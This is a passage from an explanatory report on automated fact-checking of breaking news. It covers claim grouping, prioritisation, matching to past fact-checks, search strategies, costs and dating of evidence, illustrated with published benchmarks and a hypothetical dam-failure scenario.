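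Speech is harder to divide into claims than text. Chun, Zhang and Lee (2026) point out in *When Misinformation Speaks and Converses* that speakers interrupt and correct each other, and that a claim may build up over several turns. In their test on 1,000 two-person dialogues, a model that judged claims from the transcript had an F1 of 0.680 when it was given the 15 seconds before each claim and 0.714 when it was given the whole dialogue. A live system could not get all of that gain, because the whole dialogue includes what people said after the claim.

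### Grouping posts about the same event

The rumour research behind PHEME shows how much repetition a stream contains. Zubiaga and colleagues began collecting tweets as soon as journalists on the team spotted a newsworthy event, without needing to know the rumours in advance. The journalists later sorted 2,695 rumour tweets into 250 stories, an average of about 11 each. For example, they grouped three differently worded tweets about a palace coup against Vladimir Putin into one story.

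Software can do this sorting with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. Duong and Do grouped 1,765 posts and news articles with DBSCAN, an algorithm that forms a group wherever many texts lie close together. They also used publication dates, which help separate reports of this year's flood from reports of last year's. In a test on 300 hand-labelled articles, 91.4% belonged to the main event in their group, a measure called purity.

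Grouping also helped the system find evidence. Recall on claims was 85.1% when the system used the trusted articles in a post's group as evidence, compared with 80.8% when it used the top three search results. But Duong and Do worked with a finished collection, where each claim had about three supporting articles on average. In the first hour of an event, a group may contain only posts, in which case grouping adds no evidence.

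Posts about the same event can also contradict each other. "The dam has failed" and "the dam is holding" are different claims, so the system has to group posts by claim within each event.

At 09:20 in the Norvik example, the stream contains the original post and twenty copies. Extraction produces 21 nearly identical claims, and grouping merges them into one entry in the queue:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
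| Claim | The dam at Norvik has failed |
| Time of first post | 09:00 |
| Posts making the claim | 21 |
| Separate pieces of evidence | 1 video |
| Earlier fact-checks | None found |

The system records posts and evidence in separate fields, so it can measure how widely a claim has spread without counting each copy as independent evidence. If someone posts a second video from another angle, the system adds it to the claim's existing entry as new evidence instead of lengthening the queue.

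### Deciding what to check first

Even after grouping, a busy stream yields more claims than anyone can check. Systems therefore score claims for check-worthiness. *When Hate Meets Facts* (2026) defines this by whether a claim can be checked and whether it is of public interest.

For breaking news, researchers first tried to find rumours, meaning claims not yet confirmed. A method from 2015 flagged a tweet when a reply asked something like "is this true?". Zubiaga, Liakata and Procter (2016), in *Learning Reporting Dynamics during Breaking News for Rumour Detection in Social Media*, tested it on five PHEME events and found that it caught only 6.5% of rumour tweets, because people often do not question what they read. During the unrest in Ferguson, for instance, tweets said that police had shot a teenager ten times, and the public did not question the number, though an autopsy later found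 six shots.

Their own classifier read the tweets in order and used its labels for earlier tweets to help label each new one. Trained on four events and tested on the fifth, it caught 55.6% of rumour tweets, and 66.7% of the tweets it flagged were rumours. Its F1 was 0.607, compared with 0.383 for a similar classifier that ignored the order. In every event it did worse on the first tenth of the tweets than on the second because it had few earlier tweets to use. It considered only tweets with at least 100 retweets, so it would have missed the Norvik post at 09:20.

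Newer methods turn the criteria into questions for a language model. *MultiCW* (2026) uses a prompt with nine yes-or-no questions and a final decision. A claim passes if the model answers "yes" to at least one of the first four questions and "no" to all of the other five, which ask, for example, whether the claim is common knowledge or lacks public significance. A mistaken "yes" to any of those five removes the claim. If, for illustration, each one wrongly removed 3% of good claims, independently of the others, together they would remove 1 − 0.97⁵, or 14%. One of the five asks whether the claim concerns an insignificant name, which is risky in breaking news because few people have heard of a small dam before it is in danger.

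When there are many claims to check, a score is more useful than a yes or no. In *UNH at CheckThat! 2025* (2025), a model rates claims from 0 to 10 on several criteria, including verifiability, public interest, potential harm and likelihood of being false. According to *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026), human fact-checkers such as the British organisation Full Fact also consider public interest and possible harm, as well as posts that users have flagged. The questions people send to chatbots also indicate which claims they want checked.

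These criteria can conflict. Suppose that three claims about Norvik are circulating at 09:20:

| Claim | Posts | Possible harm | Can anyone check it now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mayor ignored warnings about the dam | 400 | Moderate | Hardly, it needs documents |
| The school is closed today | 60 | Low | Yes, by calling the school |
| The dam has failed | 21 | Very high | Yes, by calling the dam authority |

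Ranking by spread alone would put the claim about the dam last, although people downstream may have to leave their homes. Here, claims should be ranked first by possible harm, and claims of similar harm by how far and especially how fast they are spreading. Professional fact-checkers do not rank claims by spread alone either. *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach* (2024) found no clear link between how viral a political narrative was and whether anyone checked it.

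When judging whether a claim is checkable, a system should distinguish claims that no evidence could settle from those whose evidence has not arrived yet. It can drop "the mayor is a disgrace", but it should keep a claim that warnings were ignored and return to it when documents appear.

How strict the filter should be depends on what its mistakes cost. Let p be the probability that a post contains a claim worth checking, M the cost of missing such a claim and C the cost of a needless check. Checking is worthwhile when pM is greater than (1 − p)C, or

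p > C / (M + C).

If missing a claim is 19 times as bad as making a needless check, the system should check anything with more than a 5% chance of being worth checking. An automatic search takes a few seconds of computing, which justifies a low threshold. A needless check by a journalist takes time from other claims, so the threshold for the human queue should be higher.

CLAIMGATE sometimes misses claims and sometimes lets through irrelevant speech. Forcha and colleagues put a filter that takes about 3 milliseconds in front of a verdict model that takes 1.84 seconds. The filter and a relevance check together let through 112 of 117 test claims. Four of the five missed claims concerned police powers, a topic that the training examples barely covered. The filter also let through 77% of an unrelated laboratory meeting at first, but only 8.7% after training on everyday conversation.

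Checking a line that contains no claim can also produce a meaningless verdict. When Forcha and colleagues sent 50 such lines straight to the verdict model, it gave six of them a verdict, including "supported" for "license and registration please".

### Matching claims with earlier fact-checks

Someone may already have checked a claim in the queue. Fact-checkers often repeat each other's work. In the study of political narratives, only 22% of the narratives had been checked by a single organisation. Claim matching looks for an earlier fact-check in two steps.

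An embedding model turns the new post and every stored fact-check into vectors, then ranks the fact-checks by cosine similarity. For vectors a and b this is a·b / (|a||b|), which equals 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A language model then reads the highest-ranked fact-checks and keeps the relevant ones. Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection*, count a fact-checked claim as relevant if the post implies it and it could help verify the post. Their annotators found only 16% of 16,000 retrieved pairs of posts and fact-checks relevant, so similarity alone does not reliably identify relevant fact-checks. The best language models separated relevant from irrelevant pairs with a macro-F1 above 0.80.

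Matching posts to existing fact-checks works well for repeated rumours. Vykopal, Hyben and colleagues (2025) report in *A Generative-AI-Driven Claim Retrieval System Capable of Detecting and Retrieving Claims* that the best embedding model put a correct fact-check in the top ten for 84% of posts, averaged over 20 languages, compared with 62% for word matching. In a separate test, the language model Mistral Large removed 90% of the irrelevant results but also 15% of the relevant ones. Its macro-F1 for verdicts rose from 0.27 to 0.63 when it was given the matched fact-checks. Matching can also help with recycled footage if a fact-checker has already traced the video and the new post's text is similar enough to retrieve that fact-check.

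These tests used posts whose claims fact-checkers had already checked, so a correct match existed for every post. A new claim has no match, but the ranking still returns the ten nearest fact-checks. Vykopal, Karamolegkou and colleagues (2025) found in *Investigating Language and Retrieval Bias in Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection* that some fact-checks appear among the nearest results for many unrelated posts. The language model must therefore be able to reject every candidate.

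Matching a new claim to a similar one in the archive can return the wrong verdict. Suppose the archive contains a fact-check from a flood two years ago that refuted the claim that the dam at Norvik had failed. The wording is identical to the new post, so the similarity is 1. Copying the old verdict would give "refuted" at 09:00, when the right answer is "not enough evidence", and again the next morning, after the dam has been breached.

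Archives make this mistake likely because most of their claims are false. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* notes that fact-checkers do not publish every investigation and tend to publish those that found a claim false or misleading. In Vykopal, Hyben and colleagues' test of verdicts, 880 of 1,000 posts were false.

Embeddings also handle dates poorly. When the same researchers used an embedding model to select fact-checks from a given date range, the results overlapped by only 2% with those from an ordinary date filter. A system should store dates in a separate field and filter on that.

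Negation causes a different problem. The same evidence bears on a claim and its negation, so it is useful to match both to the same fact-check, but the verdict has to be reversed. *When Claims Evolve* (Magomere, La Malfa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether matching still found the right fact-check after claims were edited as social media users edit them, for instance by adding typos, swapping names or inserting "not". One negation lowered the ranking score of an older embedding model, sentence-t5-large, by 27 points, but lowered the score of a newer one, SFR-Embedding-Mistral, by only 1. Copying verdicts without reading the claim is therefore more dangerous with a better embedding model, because it is more likely to match a negated claim to the original fact-check.

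The language model's instructions may not prevent this. Several prompts in *Agent-based Automated Claim Matching with Instruction-following LLMs* (2025) ask only whether two statements describe the same event, topic or idea, so "the dam has failed" and "the dam is holding" could count as a match. Stricter matching can miss true matches. In *Zero-shot and Few-shot Learning with Instruction-following LLMs for Claim Matching* (2025), models rejected some because the two claims differed in a detail, such as the number given for a speed limit.

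A loose match between a new claim and an old fact-check is good enough for collecting leads. A system should copy the old verdict only if the new claim makes the same assertion about the same people, place and time as the claim already checked. Otherwise, it can pass the old fact-check to the next stage as evidence. For example, a fact-check that traces a video to another country refutes "this video shows Norvik today", but it doesn't establish whether the dam has failed.

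### LiveFC and live audio

Debates were an early target for live checking. In 2015, Hassan and colleagues published a method for finding check-worthy claims in US presidential debates, which led to the tool ClaimBuster. As Venktesh and Setty (2024), in *LiveFC*, describe it, most work on debates checked claims afterwards and relied on clean transcripts. Their system, LiveFC, starts from the live sound and aims to show a verdict within seconds:

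1. Whisper, a speech recognition model from OpenAI, transcribes the audio whenever it contains speech.
2. At the same time, another model separates the speakers. Every half second, it analyses the latest five seconds of audio and compares the voices with those it has already heard. Timestamps then link each sentence to a speaker.
3. A language model, Mistral 7B, rewrites each sentence to be self-contained, and a smaller classifier picks out the check-worthy ones.
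4. Mistral 7B turns each claim into questions. The system searches Google, Bing, Wikipedia and other sources, including a collection of 280,000 fact-checks.
5. A ranking model selects the best passages. A verdict model decides whether each one supports or refutes the claim, and the majority determines the verdict.

Venktesh and Setty first tested LiveFC's parts separately on data from Factiverse, the company that runs it. On 100 sentences, 38 of them check-worthy, LiveFC's claim classifier had a macro-F1 of 0.899, compared with 0.695 for GPT-4. For verdicts, LiveFC scored 0.708 and GPT-4 scored 0.630. The test set is small, and LiveFC's classifier had an advantage because it was trained on other data from the same company.

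Venktesh and Setty then ran the whole system on the first US presidential debate of 2024. It found all 30 claims that PolitiFact checked, and its verdicts on them had a macro-F1 of 0.839 against PolitiFact's. But it gave verdicts on 691 claims in total. They acknowledge that some were not worth checking, and they report no accuracy for the other 661. Three people with a background in automated fact-checking rated the evidence for a sample of 20 claims at 3.5 out of 5 for completeness and 3.6 for usefulness.

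The Danish fact-checking organisation Tjekdet tried LiveFC during the European Parliament election in June 2024. Venktesh and Setty say it helped catch important claims that the fact-checkers would otherwise have missed. This suggests that a live queue is useful to journalists, but Venktesh and Setty give no figures for claims caught, errors or time saved.

Debates are also easier to fact-check than breaking events, because politicians mostly talk about matters that already have a public record. LiveFC's only verdicts are "supported" and "refuted", so it could not give the right one on the Norvik dam at 09:00. It removes duplicate evidence, but reworded copies of the post could get past that check and outvote the dam authority at 11:30.

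CLAIMGATE, by contrast, returns "not covered" when the rules it retrieves do not settle a claim. It did so correctly for all 16 such claims in its legal test, and it reached verdicts a median of 1.86 seconds after a stretch of speech ended. However, it searches a fixed collection of rules, which is faster and simpler than searching live news. For breaking news, LiveFC's first three steps are the most useful part, since they can give journalists a list of claims and their speakers before the verdicts are decided.

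## Searching for current evidence

Once a claim is in the queue, the next step is to search for evidence. Many AI systems decide case by case whether to search. If such a system answers a question about this morning's news from memory, it can deny that a widely reported event happened.

### The Maduro case

On 3 January 2026, US forces attacked Caracas and captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Shortly before 9 am Eastern Time, the magazine WIRED asked several AI services why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured its leader. According to extracts in Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*, WIRED used the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, as well as Perplexity, a search service that advertises real-time answers. Claude and Gemini searched the web and answered correctly. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen" and blamed sensational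 headlines and misinformation for the user's belief. Perplexity answered that no credible reporting supported the premise and that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025".

WIRED called such answers "expected behavior" because of the models' knowledge cutoffs. For the version of ChatGPT it used, the cutoff was September 2024. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University rejected this explanation in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) and blamed routing, the automated process that decides whether a question needs a web search.

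When the Tow Center put the same question to ChatGPT on 5 January, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model within two days, so the cutoff was probably the same on both dates. The cutoff explains why the raid wasn't in ChatGPT's training data, but not why ChatGPT failed to look it up the first time. A lack of news reports doesn't explain it either, because Claude and Gemini found reports that same morning.

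Inconsistent routing is therefore the better explanation, though the evidence for it is indirect. The companies do not disclose how their routing works, and OpenAI may have changed it after WIRED's article. A Perplexity spokesperson did tell WIRED that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so spent less computing power on it, which may have left the answer dependent on old data.

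ChatGPT made a separate mistake by denying that the raid had happened. A model with no information after September 2024 and no search results has no evidence about January 2026, so the right verdict is "not enough evidence". ChatGPT instead treated the raid's absence from its training data as proof that it had not happened. CJR warns that such answers can persuade people that accurate news has misled them.

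### When search should be compulsory

Companies limit searching because it takes time and computing power. Let e₁ be the probability of a wrong verdict from memory, e₂ the probability of a wrong verdict after a search, M the cost of a wrong verdict and C the cost of a search. Searching is worthwhile when

(e₁ − e₂) × M > C.

Suppose a search costs one cent and a wrong verdict costs ten dollars of a journalist's time (both figures are invented). The search then pays for itself if it lowers the error rate by more than 0.1 percentage points. That threshold is so low that the main question is whether searching lowers the error rate at all.

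Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenFC*, measured the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with and without its web search on six sets of claims.

| Claims | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with search |
|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC (claims checked by journalists) | 53.4% | 77.0% |
| QuanTemp++ (numbers and dates) | 44.1% | 65.2% |
| ClaimReview2024+ (recent claims, text only) | 51.3% | 66.9% |
| SciFact (scientific findings) | 79.3% | 79.3% |
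| Climate-FEVER (climate) | 48.6% | 45.6% |
| HealthFC (health) | 61.5% | 55.9% |

Search greatly improved accuracy on the kinds of claims journalists check, but it did not help with scientific findings and lowered accuracy on climate and health claims. The gains in the first three rows may be somewhat overstated because GPT-5.4 used OpenAI's own search, which may have returned published verdicts. Wang and colleagues blocked fact-checking websites in the search tool they built for the other models.

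A router could use figures like these if it could estimate e₁ for each new question. A model cannot make this estimate from memory for recent events, because its training data doesn't show what has changed since the data was collected. ChatGPT's information about Venezuela was probably consistent, but it was more than a year old. Dates are a safer basis for the decision, because a program can compare them without knowing the answer.

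This suggests that a model should search unless the claim is about a period that ended well before its knowledge cutoff. A claim without a date counts as a claim about today. The cutoff alone is not a safe limit because people keep writing about an event for months, so training data contain less about the last months before the cutoff. WIRED's question presupposed that the United States had captured Maduro but gave no date, so the rule treats this as a claim about 3 January 2026. A model with a cutoff in September 2024 would have to search.

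The rule should also cover failed searches. If the search tool is unavailable or returns nothing, the verdict on a recent claim should be "not enough evidence", however implausible the claim looks. Some fact-checking systems have no such provision. FIRE, a system from 2024, can skip the search and give a verdict when the model is confident enough. That saves money on settled facts, but a model can also be confident when it is wrong, as ChatGPT was about Maduro.

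A service that checks only breaking news can search every time, because almost every claim it receives is about the last few hours. It doesn't need a router to decide when to search.

### A search loop, step by step

A single search often returns pages that are on topic but do not answer the question. Many systems therefore search in a loop, using the results of each round to plan the next. *PASS-FC* (Zhuang, 2025) begins its loop by adding to each claim the period in which it must be true and a short description of each person, place or organisation it mentions. For the period, it uses any date the claim names, counts back from the day of the check for phrases such as "three years ago", and uses the day of the check if the claim mentions no time.

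The system then takes these steps:

1. It writes two search queries, one narrow and one broad. The narrow query can use operators, such as quotation marks for an exact phrase.
2. It can restrict the search to websites that the model considers reliable. In one example it kept Singapore's official tourism site and dropped Reddit.
3. It reads the titles and short extracts of the top ten results, without opening the pages, and concludes that the claim is supported, contradicted or inconclusive.
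4. If the verdict is "contradicted" or "inconclusive", the model reviews its work. It can then search again with new queries, other websites or up to two more languages.
5. It stops when the review finds nothing more to do, or after two rounds.

The added time period matters when a fact changes. One claim from July 2023 was that the United States had 94 operating nuclear reactors. The search returned a page from 2024 with that number and another with a count of 93 for 1 August 2023. Because PASS-FC had attached the date to the claim, it used the 2023 count and rejected the claim. Removing the time period lowered average accuracy on five benchmarks by about 2 percentage points, more than removing any other part Zhuang tested. The periods are in days or years, which is too coarse for Norvik, where the right verdict changes between 10:00 and 11:30.

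Reading more results does not always help. In a small test on 100 claims, Zhuang found that the system retrieved more of the relevant evidence as it read more extracts per query. But its macro-F1 peaked at ten extracts and then fell, because the extra ones were mostly noise.

A second round of searching can find evidence that the first one missed. Zhuang's example is a claim from 30 October 2020 that more than 225,000 people had died of COVID-19. The first round found a US count of 219,660 from two days earlier, and PASS-FC rated the claim false. The second round added queries in Spanish and Portuguese and found a report from CNN's Spanish service of at least 226,711 deaths, along with a count of 222,625 for 30 October. PASS-FC changed its verdict to true, but its explanation included the false statement that 222,625 is above 225,000. The verdict was defensible because the CNN figure supported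 the claim, but a journalist who read only the explanation would have good reason to distrust it.

The stopping rule is risky for breaking news because PASS-FC never reviews a verdict of "supported". At 09:20, a search for the Norvik claim might return ten copies of the original post. If the model took them as support, the loop would end.

### Images and claims newer than the model

PASS-FC searches only for text, but the first evidence from an event is often a picture or a video. DEFAME, a system by Braun and colleagues, checks claims that combine text and images. Its model chooses among tools such as web search and reverse image search, which looks for earlier copies of a picture. At Norvik, it could look for earlier copies of frames from the 09:00 video before anyone had written about the dam.

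Braun and colleagues also built ClaimReview2024+, a test set that makes it hard for a model to answer from memory. Wang and colleagues describe it as having 300 English claims from November 2023 to January 2025, 140 of which include an image. The training data of GPT-4o, the model behind DEFAME, end in October 2023, so GPT-4o had to look up recent events. Newer models have later cutoffs, and GPT-5.2's falls after the last of these claims, so this kind of test needs new claims for each generation of models. ClaimReview2024+ also shares a weakness with AVeriTeC, since all its claims come from published fact-checks and only 21 of the 300 have the label "not enough information".

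DEFAME's accuracy depends heavily on where it searches. With GPT-4o, it correctly judged 74.0% of the claims in AVeriTeC's development set when it used the web pages stored with the dataset. When Zhuang ran it with live Google search on the first 220 of those claims, its accuracy was 61.1%, compared with 67.3% for PASS-FC. The two DEFAME figures cover different numbers of claims, but the gap is large enough to suggest that results from a prepared collection overstate how well a system would do on the open web.

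### Training a model to search

PASS-FC and DEFAME use instructions to tell a general-purpose model how to search. Wang and colleagues instead trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to choose each step itself. The trained system, OpenFC, has one tool that runs a Google search and returns titles and extracts, and another that opens a page and has a second model summarise the information relevant to a particular question. OpenFC can use these tools up to 30 times per claim, and on average it used them 9.07 times (6.72 searches and 2.35 page visits).

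Wang and colleagues trained the small model in two stages. First, a larger search model worked through old claims while GPT-5.1 reviewed its steps and corrected the bad ones. The researchers kept 4,361 runs that reached the right verdict and used more than three tool calls, and trained the small model to imitate them. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries each claim several times and learns from the attempts that receive higher rewards. A correct verdict received 1 point, and efficient searching added a bonus of up to 0.15.

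The bonus had to discourage pointless searches without teaching the model to stop too early. An attempt with three or fewer tool calls earned no bonus. For longer attempts, Wang and colleagues multiplied the bonus by

2^(−⌊(t − t_min)/2⌋),

where t is the number of tool calls, t_min is the number in the shortest correct attempt that used more than three, and the brackets mean rounding down. If the shortest such attempt used five calls, an attempt with nine calls would earn a quarter of the bonus.

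OpenFC averaged 70.39% accuracy across the six sets of claims in the table above, compared with 50.60% for the untrained Qwen3-8B with the same tools and 64.97% for GPT-5.4 with its own search. Reinforcement learning also reduced the share of queries that the model repeated word for word on QuanTemp++, from 8.27% after the imitation stage to 0.19%.

OpenFC's lead over GPT-5.4 comes almost entirely from the datasets it was trained on. Wang and colleagues trained it on claims from AVeriTeC, QuanTemp++ and SciFact. On test claims from those three datasets, it averaged 84.1%, compared with 73.8% for GPT-5.4. On the other three datasets, OpenFC averaged 56.7% and GPT-5.4 averaged 56.1%. A trained searcher will therefore probably do best on the kind of claim it was trained on, and breaking news differs from all six datasets.

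OpenFC also rarely labels claims as lacking enough evidence, the category to which most claims belong in the first hours of an event. It recognised only 4 of the 35 such claims in AVeriTeC's development set, although Wang and colleagues had given this category extra weight in training.

### Whether more searching makes up for a larger collection

A search loop is worth its cost only if later searches find evidence that the first one missed. Pavlíček and colleagues tested this in November 2026 on 293 claims: 100 from FEVER, 100 from AVeriTeC and 93 from FEVER 2.0, a follow-up to FEVER with claims written to trip up fact-checking systems. They used one model throughout, Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters, and gave it at most eight passages per claim to base its verdict on. They compared five ways of controlling the search:

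- A single pass searches once, using the claim as the query.
- A gate asks the model after a search whether the evidence is sufficient, and allows up to three rounds.
- A ledger writes up to three questions about the claim, searches for each one and follows up those that remain open.
- A dependency controller puts each answer into the next query. It might first ask who founded a company and then where that person was born.
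- An agent chooses freely among search and reading tools, with up to six searches.

They ran these methods on small collections and then on full ones. The small collections held only evidence that annotators had selected: 46 passages for FEVER, 52 for FEVER 2.0, and between one and ten question-and-answer pairs for each AVeriTeC claim. The full collections held 5.4 million Wikipedia pages for the two FEVER datasets and 72,768 archived web documents for AVeriTeC. The table lists accuracy on the small collection first, then on the full one.

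| Search method | FEVER | FEVER 2.0 | AVeriTeC | Model calls per claim (full) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 81.0% → 62.0% | 74.2% → 57.0% | 65.0% → 36.0% | about 1 |
| Gate | 81.0% → 65.0% | 68.8% → 55.9% | 65.0% → 34.0% | 2.3 to 2.7 |
| Ledger | 81.0% → 63.0% | 69.9% → 57.0% | 64.0% → 37.0% | 4.6 |
| Agent | 80.0% → 66.0% | 66.7% → 51.6% | 65.0% → 42.0% | 7.7 to 10.9 |

In the small collections, a single pass gave the model all the annotated evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any, so the other methods had almost nothing left to find. The dependency controller did much worse than a single pass, scoring 67.0%, 51.6% and 45.0% on the three datasets, largely because the model often failed to complete one of the controller's many steps. Pavlíček and colleagues did not run it on the full collections.

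In the full collections, the accuracy of a single pass fell by 17 to 29 percentage points, and no other method recovered that loss. The agent's six-point lead on AVeriTeC is the largest gain over a single pass in the table, but it may be due to chance, because rerunning the single pass with the same settings changed its scores by two to five points. On 714 further Wikipedia claims, the agent scored 54.2% and a single pass 55.7%, although the agent used almost nine times as many model calls. When Pavlíček and colleagues reran the comparison in a way that reduced random variation, the gate gained one to four points.

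The extra searches seldom found the missing evidence. A single pass failed to retrieve all the evidence for 19 Wikipedia claims, although the collection contained it. The gate and the ledger completed the evidence for at most three more claims per dataset. The agent gave the model complete evidence for fewer claims than a single pass did, and 71 of its 293 investigations ended because it repeated an action.

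The causes of the errors also changed. With the small collections, a single pass produced 62 errors on claims that had annotated evidence, and in 56 of these the model had all the evidence. With the full collections, it produced 90 such errors. In 37 cases some of the evidence was missing from the collection, in 28 the search failed to find it, and in 20 the search found it but the verdict was still wrong. The remaining five were due to technical failures or to evidence that the system found but dropped before the verdict.

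The 29-point loss on AVeriTeC cannot be attributed to collection size alone, because the small collections contained annotators' answers, which can state the conclusion outright, while the full ones contained ordinary web pages. In addition, at least one cited page was missing for 60 of the 99 claims whose evidence came from a web page. For the other 39, correct verdicts still fell from 26 to 13.

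These results come from one small model, and a stronger one might make better use of additional searches. OpenFC's gains show that training can help a model of similar size. The test also used fixed collections rather than live news, with no pages from after the claim and none written to mislead a search engine. In breaking news, a later search can succeed because someone has published new evidence since the last one, which could not happen in this test.

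### More verdicts, and more wrong ones

On the two Wikipedia datasets, almost all of the loss came from claims labelled "not enough information". A single pass was right on 49 of 65 such claims with the small collections and on 14 with the full ones. For most of these claims, the small collections held nothing on the subject, so abstaining was easy. The full Wikipedia does have pages on the subject, and the model usually treated them as grounds for "supported" or "refuted". Pavlíček and colleagues did not check whether evidence that the annotators had missed justified some of those verdicts.

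A similar effect appears with live search. In *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, Yao, Sun and Xue (2025) had GPT-4o write false or partly false news stories, such as one about a volcanic eruption in Massachusetts. They extracted 697 claims by hand and asked GPT-4o to check each one, first from memory and then with up to five Google results.

| Outcome | From memory | With search results |
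|---|---|---|
| Right, with sound reasoning or none given | 344 (49%) | 482 (69%) |
| Right, with wrong reasoning | 5 (0.7%) | 11 (1.6%) |
| Wrong | 33 (4.7%) | 92 (13%) |
| No assessment | 315 (45%) | 112 (16%) |

GPT-4o assessed 203 more claims with search results than from memory, but it also made 59 more errors. The share of assessed claims it got wrong rose from 8.6% to 15.7%, and its accuracy on true claims fell from 87% to 67%.

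Yao and colleagues traced 55 of the 92 errors to irrelevant search results and 27 to faulty reasoning. In the other 10, the search returned nothing and GPT-4o gave a verdict anyway. In all, 114 searches returned nothing, and GPT-4o still assessed 74 of those claims. Yao and colleagues suggest that it may have taken a lack of results as a sign that the claim was false. That guess was often correct in this test, where 532 of the 697 claims were false, but it would be wrong for a true report that no one has yet confirmed, as ChatGPT was about Maduro.

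Models newer than GPT-4o also have this problem to some degree. On HealthFC claims that lacked enough evidence, GPT-5.4 correctly abstained 46% of the time with search and 60% without it. The danger is greatest in the first hours of an event, when a search for "Norvik dam" returns plenty of pages about the dam, the river and the town, but none that show whether the dam is still standing.

A system can try to prevent such verdicts by requiring a passage that directly supports them. Pavlíček and colleagues' system did this with rules that changed a verdict to "not enough information" if the model's own assessment of the passages did not support it. The rules barely reduced the number of correct verdicts on the Wikipedia claims in the small collections, but on AVeriTeC they reduced it from 71 to 65 out of 100. Most of this drop came from a rule for claims about what somebody said, which the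 program applied whenever it found a reporting verb. It mistook the noun "states" in "35% of revenue goes to states" for such a verb. The rule withheld ten verdicts, seven of which had been correct. A team that adds a safeguard should record verdicts before and after applying it to see how many correct ones it removes.

### Keeping an evidence store current

A newsroom can keep its own store of articles and official statements and add to it continuously, instead of searching the live web for every claim. Such a store gets harder to search as it grows. Pavlíček and colleagues point out that continuous updating makes a store less like their small collections and more like their full ones. Each new article may contain the sentence that settles a claim, but if it doesn't, it can displace that sentence from the limited text the model reads.

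They draw two recommendations from this but tested neither. The store should keep track of the passage that settles a claim, not just the page it is on. The team should also rerun a fixed set of test claims after every update, measuring separately whether the system finds the evidence and whether it gives the right verdict. The set should include claims that the store cannot settle, because these caused most of the errors on Wikipedia.

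For a single event, a small separate store may work better than one large archive. At Norvik, it could hold pages from the dam authority, the police, the town and local reporters, and the system would search the wider web only when those pages did not contain an answer. But the system would miss a source nobody thought to include, such as an engineer who posts photographs from the site.

How often the store updates also limits how current a verdict can be. If it updates once an hour, on the hour, the dam authority's 11:30 statement does not reach the system until 12:00. The average delay for a page published at a random time is 30 minutes. During an event, a system should therefore check the most important official pages directly every minute or two instead of waiting for the next update.

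### Time and cost per claim

The 2025 AVeriTeC shared task, a competition between fact-checking systems, set a limit of 60 seconds per claim on average. Entrants had to use open models and run on one graphics processor with 23 gigabytes of memory. Dharamvaram and Hakak, whose system SANCTUARY came third, report these results:

| System | Seconds per claim | Score |
|---|---|---|
| CTU AIC | 53.7 | 33.2% |
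| HUMANE | 29.2 | 27.1% |
| SANCTUARY | 31.7 | 25.3% |
| Baseline | 33.9 | 20.2% |

The scores are low because a correct verdict counted only if the system had also found more than half of the reference evidence. The slowest entry scored highest, but SANCTUARY and HUMANE beat the baseline in less time, so scores depended on design as well as running time. All the systems searched web pages that the organisers had already collected, an average of 794 per claim in the development set. A live system also has to wait for a search engine and websites to respond.

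Zhuang reports what PASS-FC cost to run with live Google search on two datasets totaling 691 claims. Excluding search engine fees, the model calls cost $4.74 with GPT-4o, or about 0.7 cents per claim, and $0.19 with the smaller GPT-4o-mini, or less than 0.03 cents per claim. Average accuracy across five benchmarks was 77.3% with GPT-4o and 76.0% with GPT-4o-mini, so the larger model gained only 1.3 percentage points for 25 times the price. DEFAME took about five hours and $50 to check 200 text claims, or 90 seconds and 25 cents each.

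These costs add up when a system rechecks a claim as news comes in. Checking the Norvik claim every ten minutes from 09:00 to 11:30 takes 16 checks, which would cost about 11 cents with PASS-FC and GPT-4o, and $4 with DEFAME. Only the last check could find the dam authority's statement. Repeating a cheap search throughout the morning therefore makes more sense than paying for a long investigation at 09:00.

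## Dating the evidence and the claim

A system that searches for the Norvik claim all morning collects pages written at different hours. If it mistakes the time a page was written for the time of the event it describes, the verdict can be wrong even when every page is accurate.

### Four dates

The event date is when the thing described happened, and the claim date is when someone made the claim. The publication date is when a page went online, and the modification date is when someone last changed it.

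Suppose a search for the Norvik dam finds three accurate pages:

- At 07:00 on the first day, the local newspaper published an article about the night in 1974 when an earlier dam at Norvik failed.
- At 11:30 on the first day, the dam authority published its statement that the dam is intact. At 08:10 on the second day, it added a telephone number to the same page.
- At 08:00 on the second day, a news agency confirmed the breach, which had happened at 05:40.

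| Mistake | Claim under check | Wrong verdict | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the newspaper article's publication date as the event date | The 09:00 post, checked at 09:05 | Supported | Not enough evidence |
| Using the statement's modification date as its publication date | The same words posted at 08:05 on the second day, checked at 08:15 | Refuted | Supported |
| Using the time of the check as the claim date | The first day's 09:00 post, checked at 08:15 on the second day | Supported | Refuted |

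In the second row, the new telephone number makes the authority's statement look ten minutes newer than the report of the breach.

A page published after a claim can still describe an earlier event. A claim made at 06:00 on the second day that the dam had failed was true, although confirmation came two hours later. A system needs to store both the event date and the publication date, to determine whether a claim was true and whether it could have verified it at the time.

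### Recovering a publication date

AVeriTeC records when an archive saved a copy of each web page but not when the page was published, so Lu and Setiawan wrote a program to recover the publication dates. It opens the live page, or the archived copy if that fails, and looks for the signals below, starting with the most trustworthy. The figures cover the 5,565 pieces of evidence attached to supported and refuted claims.

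| Best signal found | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Date in the page's address, such as /2020/10/30/ | 533 | 9.6% |
| Structured metadata, a field in the page's code that names the publication date | 1,603 | 28.8% |
| Generic metadata, a date in the code without a clear meaning | 96 | 1.7% |
| Archive snapshot only | 2,252 | 40.5% |
| None | 1,081 | 19.4% |

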